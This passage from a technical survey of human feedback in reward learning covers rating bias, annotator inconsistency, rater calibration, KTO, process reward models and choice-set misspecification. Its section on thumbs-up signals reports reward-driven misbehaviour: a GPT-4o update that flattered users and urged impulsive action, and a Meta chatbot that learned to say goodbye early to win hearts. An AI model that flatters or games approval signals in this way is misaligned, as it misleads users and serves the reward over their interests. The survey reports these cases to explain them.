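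| Value of the answers | Always 2.9 | Half 2.1, half 3.1 |
| Average value | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Ratings | Always 3 | Half 3, half 4 |
| Average rating | 3.0 | 3.5 |
| Average amount added by rounding | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Policy X is better by 0.3, but rounding adds 0.8 more to Y, so Y gets the higher average rating. Rounding reverses the order exactly when it favours the worse policy by more than the true difference. It therefore cannot do so if the policies' average values differ by a full step or more. Smaller differences are common, though, because new systems often improve only slightly on old ones.

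The reversal also happens only if annotators are fairly consistent. If an annotator's judgment of each answer varies evenly over a range one step wide, rounding adds half a step to every answer on average, and the bias disappears. But this variation doesn't correct for steps of unequal size.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous slider because it avoids the rounding. They also tested five-point ratings on stories written by people and by four sizes of GPT-3. Earlier work suggested five expected preferences, such as a preference for the larger models, but the ratings recovered only two. Annotators also rated human stories significantly lower than those of the largest model. When annotators instead estimated how likely they were to prefer one system over another, the results matched all five expectations. The test doesn't separate rounding from the other faults of ratings, so it cannot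 show how often rounding alone causes a reversal.

### When the same person rates the same thing twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many ratings in RLHF don't reflect a stable preference. They searched PRISM and PluriHarms for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
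|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's own rate of inconsistency | 56.4% | 36.7% |

These percentages may partly reflect real differences between the answers, as well as unreliable scoring. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical answers. The rate also depends heavily on how one collects the pairs. When the same paper applied the same similarity threshold to 43,933 PRISM pairs, 54.9% were inconsistent.

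The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. The researchers judged that the two requests in four of the pairs should get different scores, for example because one asked for more graphic detail. The other three pairs made the same request in different words. On those, 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person gave 100 to one request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

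Even that comparison depends on a researcher's judgment that the wording made no difference. The average scores for the two reactor requests were 80 and 65, so annotators as a group may have seen a difference that the researcher did not. For a pair of harmless questions about executives' education, only 5% of the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

PRISM has the clearest examples of inconsistent scoring, because some people rated the same answer to the same prompt from the same chatbot more than once. One person saw the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" to "Hello" three times and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another rated a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model twice, at 87 and 54. The task took 70 minutes on average, so the repeat ratings were probably minutes apart.

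Ghafouri and colleagues took 44 exact repeats whose scores differed by at least 15 points and sorted them by the likely cause of the difference. They attributed 25 to the lack of any real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, four to mistakes such as not reading the answer, and one to a real but unsettled view. Because they chose repeats with large differences, the sample cannot show how often scores for exact repeats differ. The causes are also the researchers' interpretations. They attributed all 18 disagreements about greetings and similar phrases to the lack of an opinion, largely because they could not think of a reason to prefer one score to another. But these scores may have differed because PRISM showed up to four answers together at the start of a conversation, and the same greeting could score higher beside worse answers.

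Inconsistency matters for training if it changes the overall verdict on an answer or a request. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on the 150 PluriHarms requests by repeatedly drawing five annotators and taking a score of 50 as the border between harmless and harmful. Using only the more consistent half of the annotators changed the verdict on 17 requests, or 11%, and using only the less consistent half changed 11 verdicts. They report that filtering out inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests, but this figure seems to be the sum of the two results, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Drawing from a random half would also flip some close verdicts, so the effect of inconsistency itself is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

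The more consistent half also gave harm ratings that were 13 points higher on average. The measure of consistency compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much random selections of that person's ratings varied. It did not test whether people gave the same request the same rating twice. A theme can contain both mild and serious requests, so a person with steady standards can look inconsistent. The 13-point gap therefore does not establish that unreliable annotators tend to underrate harm, which would be a serious bias.

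Ghafouri and colleagues also consider that annotators may have been inattentive, but they report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. Errors may also average out over many judgments, and statistical models with separate settings for each annotator may account for much of the rest. The researchers reply that averaging doesn't remove errors that tend in the same direction, but they accept that the effect on trained models is an open question.

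Retesting is fairly cheap. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. For five annotators who make 2,000 judgments each at $0.50 per judgment, repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

### Feedback that depends on the current policy

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) more directly tested Knox and Stone's observation that trainers raise their standards as a learner improves. Participants trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. After each step, they gave feedback on a slider that ran from −50 (punishment) to 50 (reward).

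The researchers scripted the dog's behaviour. In the first two rounds, one group saw it cross the forbidden squares, a second saw it take a safe detour, and a third saw it take the best route. In the final round, every dog took the detour. The first step of that round was identical for all three groups, but their average scores differed:

| Earlier behaviour | Average score for the same step |
|---|---|
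| Crossed the forbidden squares | +9.8 |
| Took the safe detour | −18.3 |
| Took the best route | −10.8 |

The detour was an improvement only for the group that had seen the dog do worse. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore interpret feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Here Q(s, a) is the expected future reward if the learner takes action a in situation s and then follows its current policy. V(s) is the expected future reward if it follows the policy in s as well.

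For example, suppose three actions have Q values of 0, 5 and 10. The middle action has an advantage of about 5 when the learner nearly always chooses the worst action, because V is then about 0, but its advantage drops to about −5 once the learner nearly always chooses the best action and V rises to about 10. The best action's advantage falls from about 10 towards 0 as the learner adopts it, which fits trainers' habit of praising good behaviour less once it becomes routine.

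A learner that treats feedback as a fixed score misreads both changes. It may conclude that a mastered action has become worse because the trainer has stopped praising it. MacGlashan and colleagues saw TAMER, Knox and Stone's method, unlearn behaviour in this way on a robot. Their own algorithm, COACH, adjusts the policy directly. If the trainer gives feedback f, the policy's parameters θ change by

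Δθ = α · f · ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where α sets the size of the step and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback makes the action more likely and negative feedback makes it less likely. MacGlashan and colleagues show that this reaches a local optimum if the feedback equals Q(s, a) minus any baseline that is the same for every action in that situation. The trainer's baseline can therefore drift without spoiling the result.

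A small wheeled robot learned five behaviours through COACH, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) extended the algorithm to learn from raw images in Minecraft. Shah, Halpern and colleagues found in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) that COACH can still behave suboptimally when trainers express advantage, immediate reward or agreement with a target policy. They proved that a modified version converges for all three kinds of feedback.

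Feedback of this kind no longer measures absolute quality, because a score of zero means "no better than usual". This is a problem for chatbot developers, who often collect ratings over several rounds of training. If an answer that earned a 6 in the first round would earn a 4 in the fifth, a reward model trained on all the rounds may rank old, mediocre answers above newer, better ones. Having raters score a few of the same answers in every round would show how far their standards have moved.

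### Standardizing and anchoring

The simplest correction for different scales subtracts each annotator's average from her ratings and divides the results by her standard deviation. If the lenient annotator uses 6 and 7 equally often, her marks become −1 and 1. If the strict annotator uses 2, 3, 4 and 5 equally often, her marks become −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. The answer with the wrong dose now scores −1 and the sound answer scores 1.34, so the sound answer correctly ranks higher.

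Standardizing works only if both annotators saw answers of similar quality and differed only in how they used the scale. If the lenient annotator read two excellent answers, standardizing would make one of them look poor. It also gives every annotator an average of zero, so readers can no longer tell from the data whether the answers were good or bad overall. It cannot correct unequal steps on the scale, because it rescales every step by the same factor.

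Standardizing also erases real differences of opinion. Li and colleagues found that people with more experience of toxic behaviour online gave higher harm ratings. These raters may use higher numbers for the same judgment, or they may notice harms that others miss. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right.

Anchor examples address differences in how raters use a scale before anyone gives a rating. PluriHarms used a question about today's weather in Seattle to mark 0 and a request for help trafficking children to mark 100. Two anchors are enough to correct both the position and the stretch of a scale, because two points determine a straight line, while a single anchor would leave the stretch unknown.

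Ethayarajh and Jurafsky build on a result by the computer scientist Boutilier that gives conditions under which averaging across people is sound. Everyone must agree on the best and worst outcomes and give each of them the same value, which assumes that the difference between the two matters equally to everyone. A rating of 50 then means that the person values the answer as much as an even chance of getting the best or the worst outcome.

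Machine translation may meet these conditions, since a developer can supply a correct and an incorrect translation. Open-ended writing does not, because a story can be excellent in many ways and people will disagree about which is best. Anchors also don't guarantee steady ratings between the extremes. For example, the person who rated the two reactor requests 100 and 0 had seen both PluriHarms anchors.

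### Estimating each rater's scale

Developers can also estimate each annotator's scale from her ratings. With few ratings the estimate is unreliable, so Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, combines it with the average for everyone. The method, per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage, has four steps:

1. Train one reward model on everyone's data.
2. For each rater j, fit a straight line that predicts her ratings from the model's scores: s = αⱼ · r + βⱼ. The slope αⱼ shows how much she stretches the scale, and the offset βⱼ shows how high she starts.
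3. Estimate how much the true slopes and offsets vary between raters (τ²), and how uncertain each rater's own estimate is (V).
4. Replace each estimate with ω times the rater's own value plus (1 − ω) times the average for all raters, where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

Suppose offsets vary between raters with a standard deviation of 10 points, and individual ratings vary around each rater's line with a standard deviation of 20. Then τ² is 100, and V for the offset is 400 divided by the number of ratings. If a rater's first four ratings run 20 points above average, ω is 0.5 and her estimated offset is 10 points. If the pattern holds until she has given 36 ratings, ω rises to 0.9 and the correction to 18 points.

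Raj tested the method on 1,394 PRISM participants by predicting ratings that he had kept out of the fit:

| Adjustment | Typical error, in points |
|---|---|
| None | 27.1 |
| One line for everyone | 25.5 |
| A separate line for each rater | 23.7 |
| Separate lines with shrinkage | 23.3 |

Fitting a separate line for each rater, with shrinkage, reduced the error by 8.6% compared with fitting one line for everyone. Most of the improvement came from the separate lines rather than the shrinkage, and most of that came from letting the offsets differ. This suggests that PRISM raters differ more in their baseline ratings than in how widely they spread their ratings across the scale. A straight line for each person still left an error of 23 points.

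Shrinkage is most useful when ratings are scarce. It did worse than the common line when a rater had given three ratings, but better once they had given five. Separate lines without shrinkage needed about 20 ratings to beat the common line. Shrinkage increased the error for 28% of raters, and it pulls raters' lines most strongly towards the average when they have given few ratings. Raj warns that this could disadvantage people from underrepresented groups and recommends checking for it.

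The method assumes that a rater's line stays the same over time. When Raj fitted each rater's line to their earlier ratings and tested it on later ones, the improvement was still 7.6%. The PRISM task was short, so this is little evidence about drift over weeks or months.

The method also cannot distinguish a strict rater from a dissatisfied one. Someone who scores every answer 10 points below the prediction gets the same low offset whether she uses lower numbers or likes the answers less. Raj attributes most of the variation in slopes on PRISM to differences in what people value.

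These corrections apply a rising straight line to the scores, which preserves their order, so the reward model still prefers the same answers. Accuracy on pairs was 68.3% with and without shrinkage. The corrected scores can still affect training because the gaps between them are different sizes. When Raj used the corrected scores to relabel preference pairs and trained new policies on the relabeled pairs, accuracy on pairs from unseen users rose by 12.9 points in seven runs with one model.

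### Item response theory

School examiners face a similar problem when students sit different tests. Item response theory separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions, and it can separate an answer's quality from an annotator's strictness in the same way. In a common version, the probability that answer i passes test c is

P(pass) = σ( γ_c · (θᵢ − b_c) ),

where θᵢ is the quality of the answer and b_c is the difficulty of the test, meaning the quality at which an answer passes half the time. The discrimination γ_c says how sharply the test separates answers above that point from answers below it.

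We can treat each annotator's decision to give at least a 5 as a test whose difficulty is the annotator's strictness. If γ is 1, an answer with quality 1 would get at least a 5 from the strict annotator (difficulty 2) 27% of the time and from the lenient one (difficulty −1) 88% of the time. Fitting the model means finding the qualities and difficulties that make the observed ratings most probable. Annotators must rate some of the same answers, or be linked by a chain of other annotators who do, because otherwise high ratings could equally come from a lenient annotator or a good batch of answers.

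Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, used the theory to remove the separate constant that comparisons leave for each prompt. They studied search results rather than chatbot answers and used AI judges instead of annotators. The judges first compared documents found for the same query, and these comparisons produced Bradley-Terry scores. The judges then checked every document against five yes-or-no criteria, from being on topic to treating the topic in depth. The criteria were the same for all queries, so the researchers could find the shift and stretch that put each query's scores on a common scale.

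The order within each query stayed the same, but comparisons between queries improved. The correlation between a query's average score and the average grade from human annotators rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The approach assumes that each criterion is equally demanding for every query and that all five criteria measure the same underlying quality. These assumptions are plausible for relevance but harder to defend for a chatbot answer, which can be accurate but unkind.

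### Treating ratings as ordered classes

Developers who don't trust the distances between ratings can keep only their order. An earlier method for robots did this by dividing the reward scale into intervals, one for each rating. Its loss pulls the reward for every motion rated "good" towards the middle of the "good" interval, so it discourages giving different rewards to a barely good motion and an excellent one that were both rated "good".

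Kharyal and colleagues avoid the intervals. Their method, R4, draws one motion from each rating class, ranks the motions by predicted reward and penalises the mean squared difference between the motions' ranks and their ratings. Suppose the motions have ratings 1, 2 and 0, and the reward model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and it reaches zero when the ranks match the ratings. Training uses a smooth approximation of the ranking, so that small changes to the reward model can reduce the loss.

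R4's best solutions are provably the reward functions that put every motion in a higher class above every motion in a lower one, and only those, if a person sorts motions without error and the reward model can represent her true reward. R4 also lets people add or merge classes during training. For example, a trainer can distinguish several kinds of poor motion early on and merge them once the robot improves. In a study with human ratings on two simulated robot tasks, R4 did better than the earlier method, although participants' ratings varied widely.

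The loss depends only on ranks, so it discards the absolute level and the preference strength that made ratings attractive. Ratings still provide more information than separate comparisons would, because each new rating orders a motion against every motion in the other classes. But the loss does not correct for differences between annotators. If developers pool the lenient and strict annotators' ratings, the answer with the wrong dose is still in class 6 and the sound answer is still in class 5.

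*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) removes the effect of lenient or strict scoring by comparing scores only when they come from the same annotator. When an annotator scores two answers to the same prompt, the method keeps only which score is higher, or records a tie. A lenient annotator's 7 against 6 and a strict annotator's 5 against 2 both become one vote for the first answer.

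The method estimates how reliable each annotator is. Each annotator has a table giving the probability of each vote when the true preference is for the first answer, the second or neither. The algorithm starts with a guess about the true preferences, finds the tables that best fit it, uses them to improve the guess, and repeats until the results settle. In training, pairs on which reliable annotators agree count for more. The method assumes that every pair has a single true preference, so an annotator with consistent but unusual tastes looks unreliable, and her votes count for less.

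## Label sets

In label feedback, an annotator assigns an output to a category from a fixed list. Unlike the points on a 1-to-7 rating scale, which run from worse to better, the categories need not have any order. *BioPRM* (2026), a system for checking laboratory protocols, sorts faulty steps by whether the error is in the action, object, parameter or state, and none of these types ranks above another.

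Several labels can also apply to the same answer. An answer about painkillers can be friendly, too long and wrong about a dose. Three yes-or-no labels would record all three facts, while a single rating would merge them into one number.

### From labels to rewards

Developers usually train a classifier, a model that estimates how likely an annotator is to apply the label. If s is 1 when the annotator applied the label and 0 when she did not, the loss for one answer is

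−s · log σ(u(x, y)) − (1 − s) · log( 1 − σ(u(x, y)) ),

where u is the classifier's score. With unlimited labels, σ(u) settles at the share of annotators who would apply the label. If 90% of them call an answer acceptable, u is 2.2, and if 60% do, u is 0.41. Either the probability or the score can serve as the reward.

Suppose annotators call an answer acceptable with probability σ(r(x, y) − t), where t is the standard they apply. This formula resembles Bradley-Terry, with a fixed standard in place of the second answer. Unlimited labels would then determine r − t for every answer. A value above zero means that most annotators would accept the answer, which comparisons cannot establish. If the standard is the same for every prompt, labels also put answers to different prompts on one scale.

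Labels lose differences of degree within a category. A perfectly accurate annotator marks both a slightly wrong dose and a tenfold overdose as "contains an error", so collecting more of her labels would not distinguish them. Less careful annotators might catch the overdose more often, but as with choice frequencies, that would only reflect how easy the error is to see.

With several labels, a common approach is to subtract a penalty for each fault:

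R(x, y) = r(x, y) − Σ wₖ · pₖ(x, y),

where r is a reward learned from preferences, pₖ is the estimated probability that the answer has fault k, and wₖ is the size of the penalty. With a weight of 5 for wrong doses and 0.5 for a cold tone, an answer that probably has a wrong dose (p = 0.9) loses 4.5 points, and one that probably sounds cold (p = 0.8) loses 0.4. The labels don't determine these weights, so someone has to choose them.

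### Thumbs up or down

The simplest label set has two categories, thumbs up and thumbs down. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train a policy directly on such labels, with no pairs and no separate reward model. As in DPO, the policy's own probabilities stand in for the reward:

r(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ).

This is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The loss for each answer is

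- after a thumbs up: λ₊ · ( 1 − σ( b · (r(x, y) − z₀) ) )
- after a thumbs down: λ₋ · ( 1 − σ( b · (z₀ − r(x, y)) ) )

The weights λ₊ and λ₋ balance the two labels when one is much more common, and b sets how quickly the loss levels off. The reference point z₀ is the average of r over the policy's own answers, which measures how far the policy has drifted from its starting model. If the policy raises the probability of a good answer in a way that also increases its overall drift, z₀ rises too and the loss barely improves. The idea of a reference point comes from Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to one.

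The loss is steepest where r equals z₀, and about 1/38 as steep where b · (r − z₀) is 5 or −5. A thumbs down on an answer that the policy strongly favours therefore has little effect. This protects training from misclicks, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the policy may also ignore correct labels that are hard to learn from.

In their experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On a school mathematics test, one model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after DPO. KTO also did better than DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. The KTO model's answers then beat reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for the DPO model, though the margin of error was almost four points for each.

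However, the researchers made most of these labels from datasets of comparisons, counting each preferred answer as a thumbs up and each rejected one as a thumbs down, an assumption they call naive. The experiments therefore show that training can work without pairs, but not that labels from real users are as good as annotators' comparisons.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, ran a similar check on reward models. They kept one answer from each pair in an Anthropic dataset, labeled it as accepted or rejected, and trained a classifier on these labels. The classifier predicted preferences about 3% less accurately than a Bradley-Terry model trained on the full pairs. So the binary format loses little accuracy when the judgments come from annotators who saw both answers.

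KTO is still used for some purposes. *MR-Align* (2025), for example, builds on it to make reasoning models more factual. Companies with large products have mostly trained classifiers to predict their users' clicks instead.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

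Besides adding the thumbs ratings, the update changed how the model used user feedback more generally, its memory of users and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI thought the thumbs ratings had probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect. Because several things changed at once, it is impossible to tell from this episode how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs ratings.

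OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval would tend to pass. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but no evaluation before release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update. It began a full rollback on 28 April. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

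A thumbs up records that a user approved of an answer, but not why. Suppose answer B about painkillers is warm and clear but gives the wrong dose. A user who doesn't know the right dose may click thumbs up because the answer is warm. The record would be the same if the dose had been correct and she had checked it. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies small models that learn from their users, advises trusting a verdict only when the user can check the result.

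### Who clicks

Most users never click thumbs up or thumbs down, and those who do may differ from the rest. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) describes a hypothetical product in which 5% of answers get a thumbs up and 10% get a thumbs down. If half the answers are good, and users click only the thumb that fits, they rate 10% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones. But the totals would be the same if only a third of the answers were good and users rated 15% of both kinds. Clicks alone therefore don't determine what share of the answers are good. The proposed remedy starts from an assumption about how often people click, and its estimate depends on that assumption unless the developer has other evidence of quality.

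Han and colleagues, who work at Meta, studied an even rarer signal. Users of the Meta AI chatbot can put a heart on a message, and they do so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples, treating every message without a heart as a negative, and used its predictions as one of three rewards. They then tested three versions of the chatbot on real users:

| Weight on predicted hearts | Change in hearts | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
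|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average prediction had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts. But people often gave hearts to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions. The classifier was also poor at distinguishing factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised proper refusals because users rarely reward them.

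*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems with thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings on Meta's chat characters. Users often left an early clarifying question unrated and rated the final answer, so a model trained to predict ratings scored long answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to rate at the end of a chat, where flattery is common. The ratio of positive to negative ratings varied so much between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation, that a model could predict ratings by recognising the type of conversation.

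For these reasons, Nie and colleagues used predicted thumbs ratings only to help choose among candidate answers for the training data, and kept trained annotators' comparisons as the main reward for reinforcement learning. This limits how far the policy can exploit the habits of people who click, though it doesn't remove those habits from the data.

### Labels for each step

A label on a whole answer does not show where the answer went wrong. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people labeled each step of AI-written solutions to hard mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions.

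For nearly all of the data, annotators stopped at the first negative step. If we ignore the difference between positive and neutral, a ten-step solution therefore has eleven possible results, with the first error at one of the ten steps or no error at all. That is up to 3.5 bits of information, compared with one bit for labeling the whole solution right or wrong. The labels don't show whether the steps after the first error were sound.

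The researchers trained a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied these probabilities to score the solution. This puts longer solutions at a slight disadvantage. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 82%, and twenty give 67%. When the researchers used the model to choose among 1,860 solutions to each test problem, the chosen solution was correct 78.2% of the time. Scoring each solution by its lowest step probability gave 77.6%, and some later systems use that rule, such as the one in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026).

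On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process reward model, which was trained on step labels, picked correct solutions 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained only on whether the final answer was right. The two models had learned from different solutions, so the difference could not be attributed to the labels alone. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which a large reward model, in place of human annotators, supplied both kinds of label for the same solutions. Step labels gave better results at every amount of data, probably because a label on a whole solution doesn't identify which step caused the failure.

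The meaning of "neutral" was less settled. The main description applies it to ambiguous steps, such as a misleading step or a poor but technically valid suggestion. The labeling instructions apply it to steps that are correct and easy to check but make no progress. The confusion did little harm to the final result, since counting neutral steps as negative rather than positive lowered the score only from 78.2% to 77.4%. But in an early phase, when annotators extended solutions one step at a time, some solutions ended up with long runs of reasonable neutral steps that made no progress. *VersaPRM* (2025), which extends step labels to subjects beyond mathematics, explicitly defines its middle category, "OK", as a step that is correct but redundant, or that makes only limited progress.

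Developers have since turned to software for many step labels, and each automatic method makes its own kind of mistake:

- Sampling: *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment* (2026) generates continuations from each step and labels the step by how well they turn out. When people checked 450 of the labels, they changed 46.
- An AI annotator: In *PRO-Step* (2026), the research team's labels matched the AI annotator's 84% of the time. In a second check, against a leading AI model, agreement beyond chance was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer but only 0.12 for reasoning steps, where the annotator had to decide whether a thought added anything useful.
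- A proof checker: *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, and labels the step by whether the translation passes. One mathematically sound step got a negative label because the translation named a theorem in a form that Lean did not accept.

The step labeled as the first error depends on the labeling convention. LeanPRM's labels mark the first step that lacks a justification, while the benchmark used to test it counts a missing justification as an error only if it affects whether the solution is valid. A true but unexplained step can therefore be the first error in LeanPRM's labels without counting as an error in the benchmark.

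### Labels for broken rules

Step labels in mathematics mostly record correctness. For a chatbot, the type of fault matters as well. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), Glaese, McAleese and colleagues trained DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow on 23 rules, including bans on threats, financial advice and claims to have feelings. Annotators tried to make Sparrow break a particular rule and then said whether it had.

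A single classifier takes a conversation and any one of the rules and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule. For reinforcement learning, the researchers averaged the scores for all the rules, rescaled the result and added it to a reward learned from preferences. Averaging gives each rule the same weight, so a threat lowers the average no more than a financial tip does. Before rescaling, an answer that certainly broke one rule and followed the other 22 would score 0.96 out of 1.

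Asking annotators about specific rules gave clearer data than asking about harm in general. Chance-corrected agreement between annotators was 0.53 on whether the chatbot had broken any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it had been harmful in general. Classifiers also learned more from the specific labels. Given a random harmful conversation and a random harmless one, a classifier with separate rules ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a general safety classifier. With half the data, the classifier with separate rules was still correct 81% of the time.

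The finished chatbot broke the targeted rule in 8% of conversations where people tried to make it do so. But it did not improve on some rules, including the one on medical advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest that they had collected too little data on some rules, and that annotators who compared answers may have picked rule-breaking ones without knowing the rules. A category like medical advice can also leave out important differences between answers. All three painkiller answers might count as medical advice, in which case the wrong dose would get the same label as the right one.

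When annotators looked for any harm they could find, at least 19 of 566 conversations contained one that no specific rule covered. Labels on single conversations also miss patterns that appear only across many conversations. For example, a chatbot might never insult women but still rarely mention them when users ask about notable scientists.

Sparrow's annotators could also add a label to a comparison to mark all of its answers as low quality. Training then pushed the scores of those answers below zero. This label takes little extra effort and provides some information about absolute quality, which comparisons alone lack.

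Newer systems often use an AI judge with a rubric to do the checking, but people still supply some of the labels. Nie and colleagues at Meta had annotators tag replies that violated a character's instructions and rewrite them if both options failed. The violation rate, as measured by an AI judge, fell from 26.6% to 5.8% over seven versions of the model.

### When neither label fits

A label set with too few categories forces annotators to give labels they don't believe. Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023) faced this problem in *Explore, Establish, Exploit* when they asked people to label 20,000 GPT-3 statements as true or false by common knowledge. Some statements were opinions, such as "Rainforests are amazing places", and others were vague or too obscure for most people to judge. The resulting dataset, CommonClaim, therefore includes a third label, "neither".

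Two people labeled each statement, and they agreed on 60.5% of them. For another 27.7%, one chose "neither" and the other chose true or false, so the new category was hard to separate from the other two. In the final data, 60% of the statements are labeled true, 22% false and 18% neither.

The last group is less uniform than its name suggests, because it includes statements that one person called true and the other false. Those make up 11.7% of the dataset, so both people chose "neither" for only about 6% of all statements. The category also combines opinions with obscure facts, so a chatbot's mistake about an obscure fact can get the same label as its praise for rainforests, which is not a mistake.

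## When the assumed options are wrong: choice-set misspecification

A choice is evidence about someone's preferences only relative to the options she had, so not choosing an option is evidence against it only if she could have chosen it. For example, without the "neither" label in CommonClaim, annotators would have had to label opinions as true or false, and a learner would have treated those labels as what the annotators actually believed.

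*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) examines learners that are wrong about the options a person chose from. A person with reward θ picks feedback c from her actual choice set C_H with probability P(c | θ, C_H), given by Jeon and colleagues' choice formula. The learner sees c and updates its belief about θ to P(θ | c, C_R), where C_R is the set it assumes she chose from. The choice set is misspecified when C_R and C_H differ, even if the learner is right about everything else, including how reliably she chooses.

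In their main example, a shop sells an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging and a cheaper, plain packet with more peanuts. A shopper notices only the flashy one and buys it. A robot watching her assumes she saw both.

Suppose β is 1 and the robot thinks two reward functions are equally likely. "Likes flashy packaging" gives the flashy packet 2 and the plain one 0, and "likes good value" gives the reverse. If she had seen both packets, she would have bought the flashy one 88% of the time under the first function and 12% under the second. The robot assumes she did see both, so its belief that she likes flashy packaging rises from 50% to 88%. But she had only the flashy packet to choose from, so she would have bought it under either function, and the belief should have stayed at 50%. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* (Barseghyan, Coughlin and colleagues, 2019), an economics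 paper on the same problem, says that a choice from a set of one "reveals nothing about her preferences".

More data make the error worse. After five identical shopping trips, the robot is 99.995% sure that she likes flashy packaging.

### Five classes of error

Freedman and colleagues classify these errors by how the two sets overlap and by whether the person could choose the option with the highest true reward across both sets.

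| Class | The learner's set | Did the person have the best option? | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Leaves out some of her options | Yes | 0.04 |
| A2 | Adds options she lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| A3 | Leaves out some and adds others | Yes | −0.001 |
| B2 | Adds options she lacked | No | 0.23 |
| B3 | Leaves out some and adds others | No | 2.06 |

There is no B1, because if the learner's set only leaves out some of the person's options, it cannot contain an option she lacked. The table also omits the case where the learner's set is missing the best option. The person would choose that option, and the learner would observe a choice that its assumptions ruled out. Freedman and colleagues advise falling back on a safe default behaviour when that happens.

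The peanut example belongs to class A2 if the shopper likes flashy packaging, and to B2 if she would have preferred the plain packet. In the A2 case, the robot's belief moves closer to the truth, but for a bad reason.

The regret figures come from simulations on four 20-by-20 grids. A robot starts in one corner and has 35 moves to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Its reward depends on the goal, the lava it crosses and the number of steps it takes. For each class, the researchers drew six pairs of choice sets on each grid, which made 24 runs. In each run, a simulated person demonstrated the best route in her set. The robot inferred the reward once with her real set and once with the wrong one, and planned a route each time. Regret is how much less true reward it earned with the wrong set, so a negative figure means the error helped.

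Median regret was zero in every class, because the wrong set usually didn't change the robot's behaviour enough to matter. The average for B3 was much higher than the others, but one run with a regret of 24.7 accounts for half of it. With 24 runs per class, none of the averages is clearly different from zero. I take the experiment as proof that B3 can go very badly wrong, not as an estimate of how often it does.

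The robot tended to be overconfident about the reward in A1 and A3 and underconfident in A2 and B2. This pattern doesn't always hold, because in the peanut example an added option made the robot overconfident.

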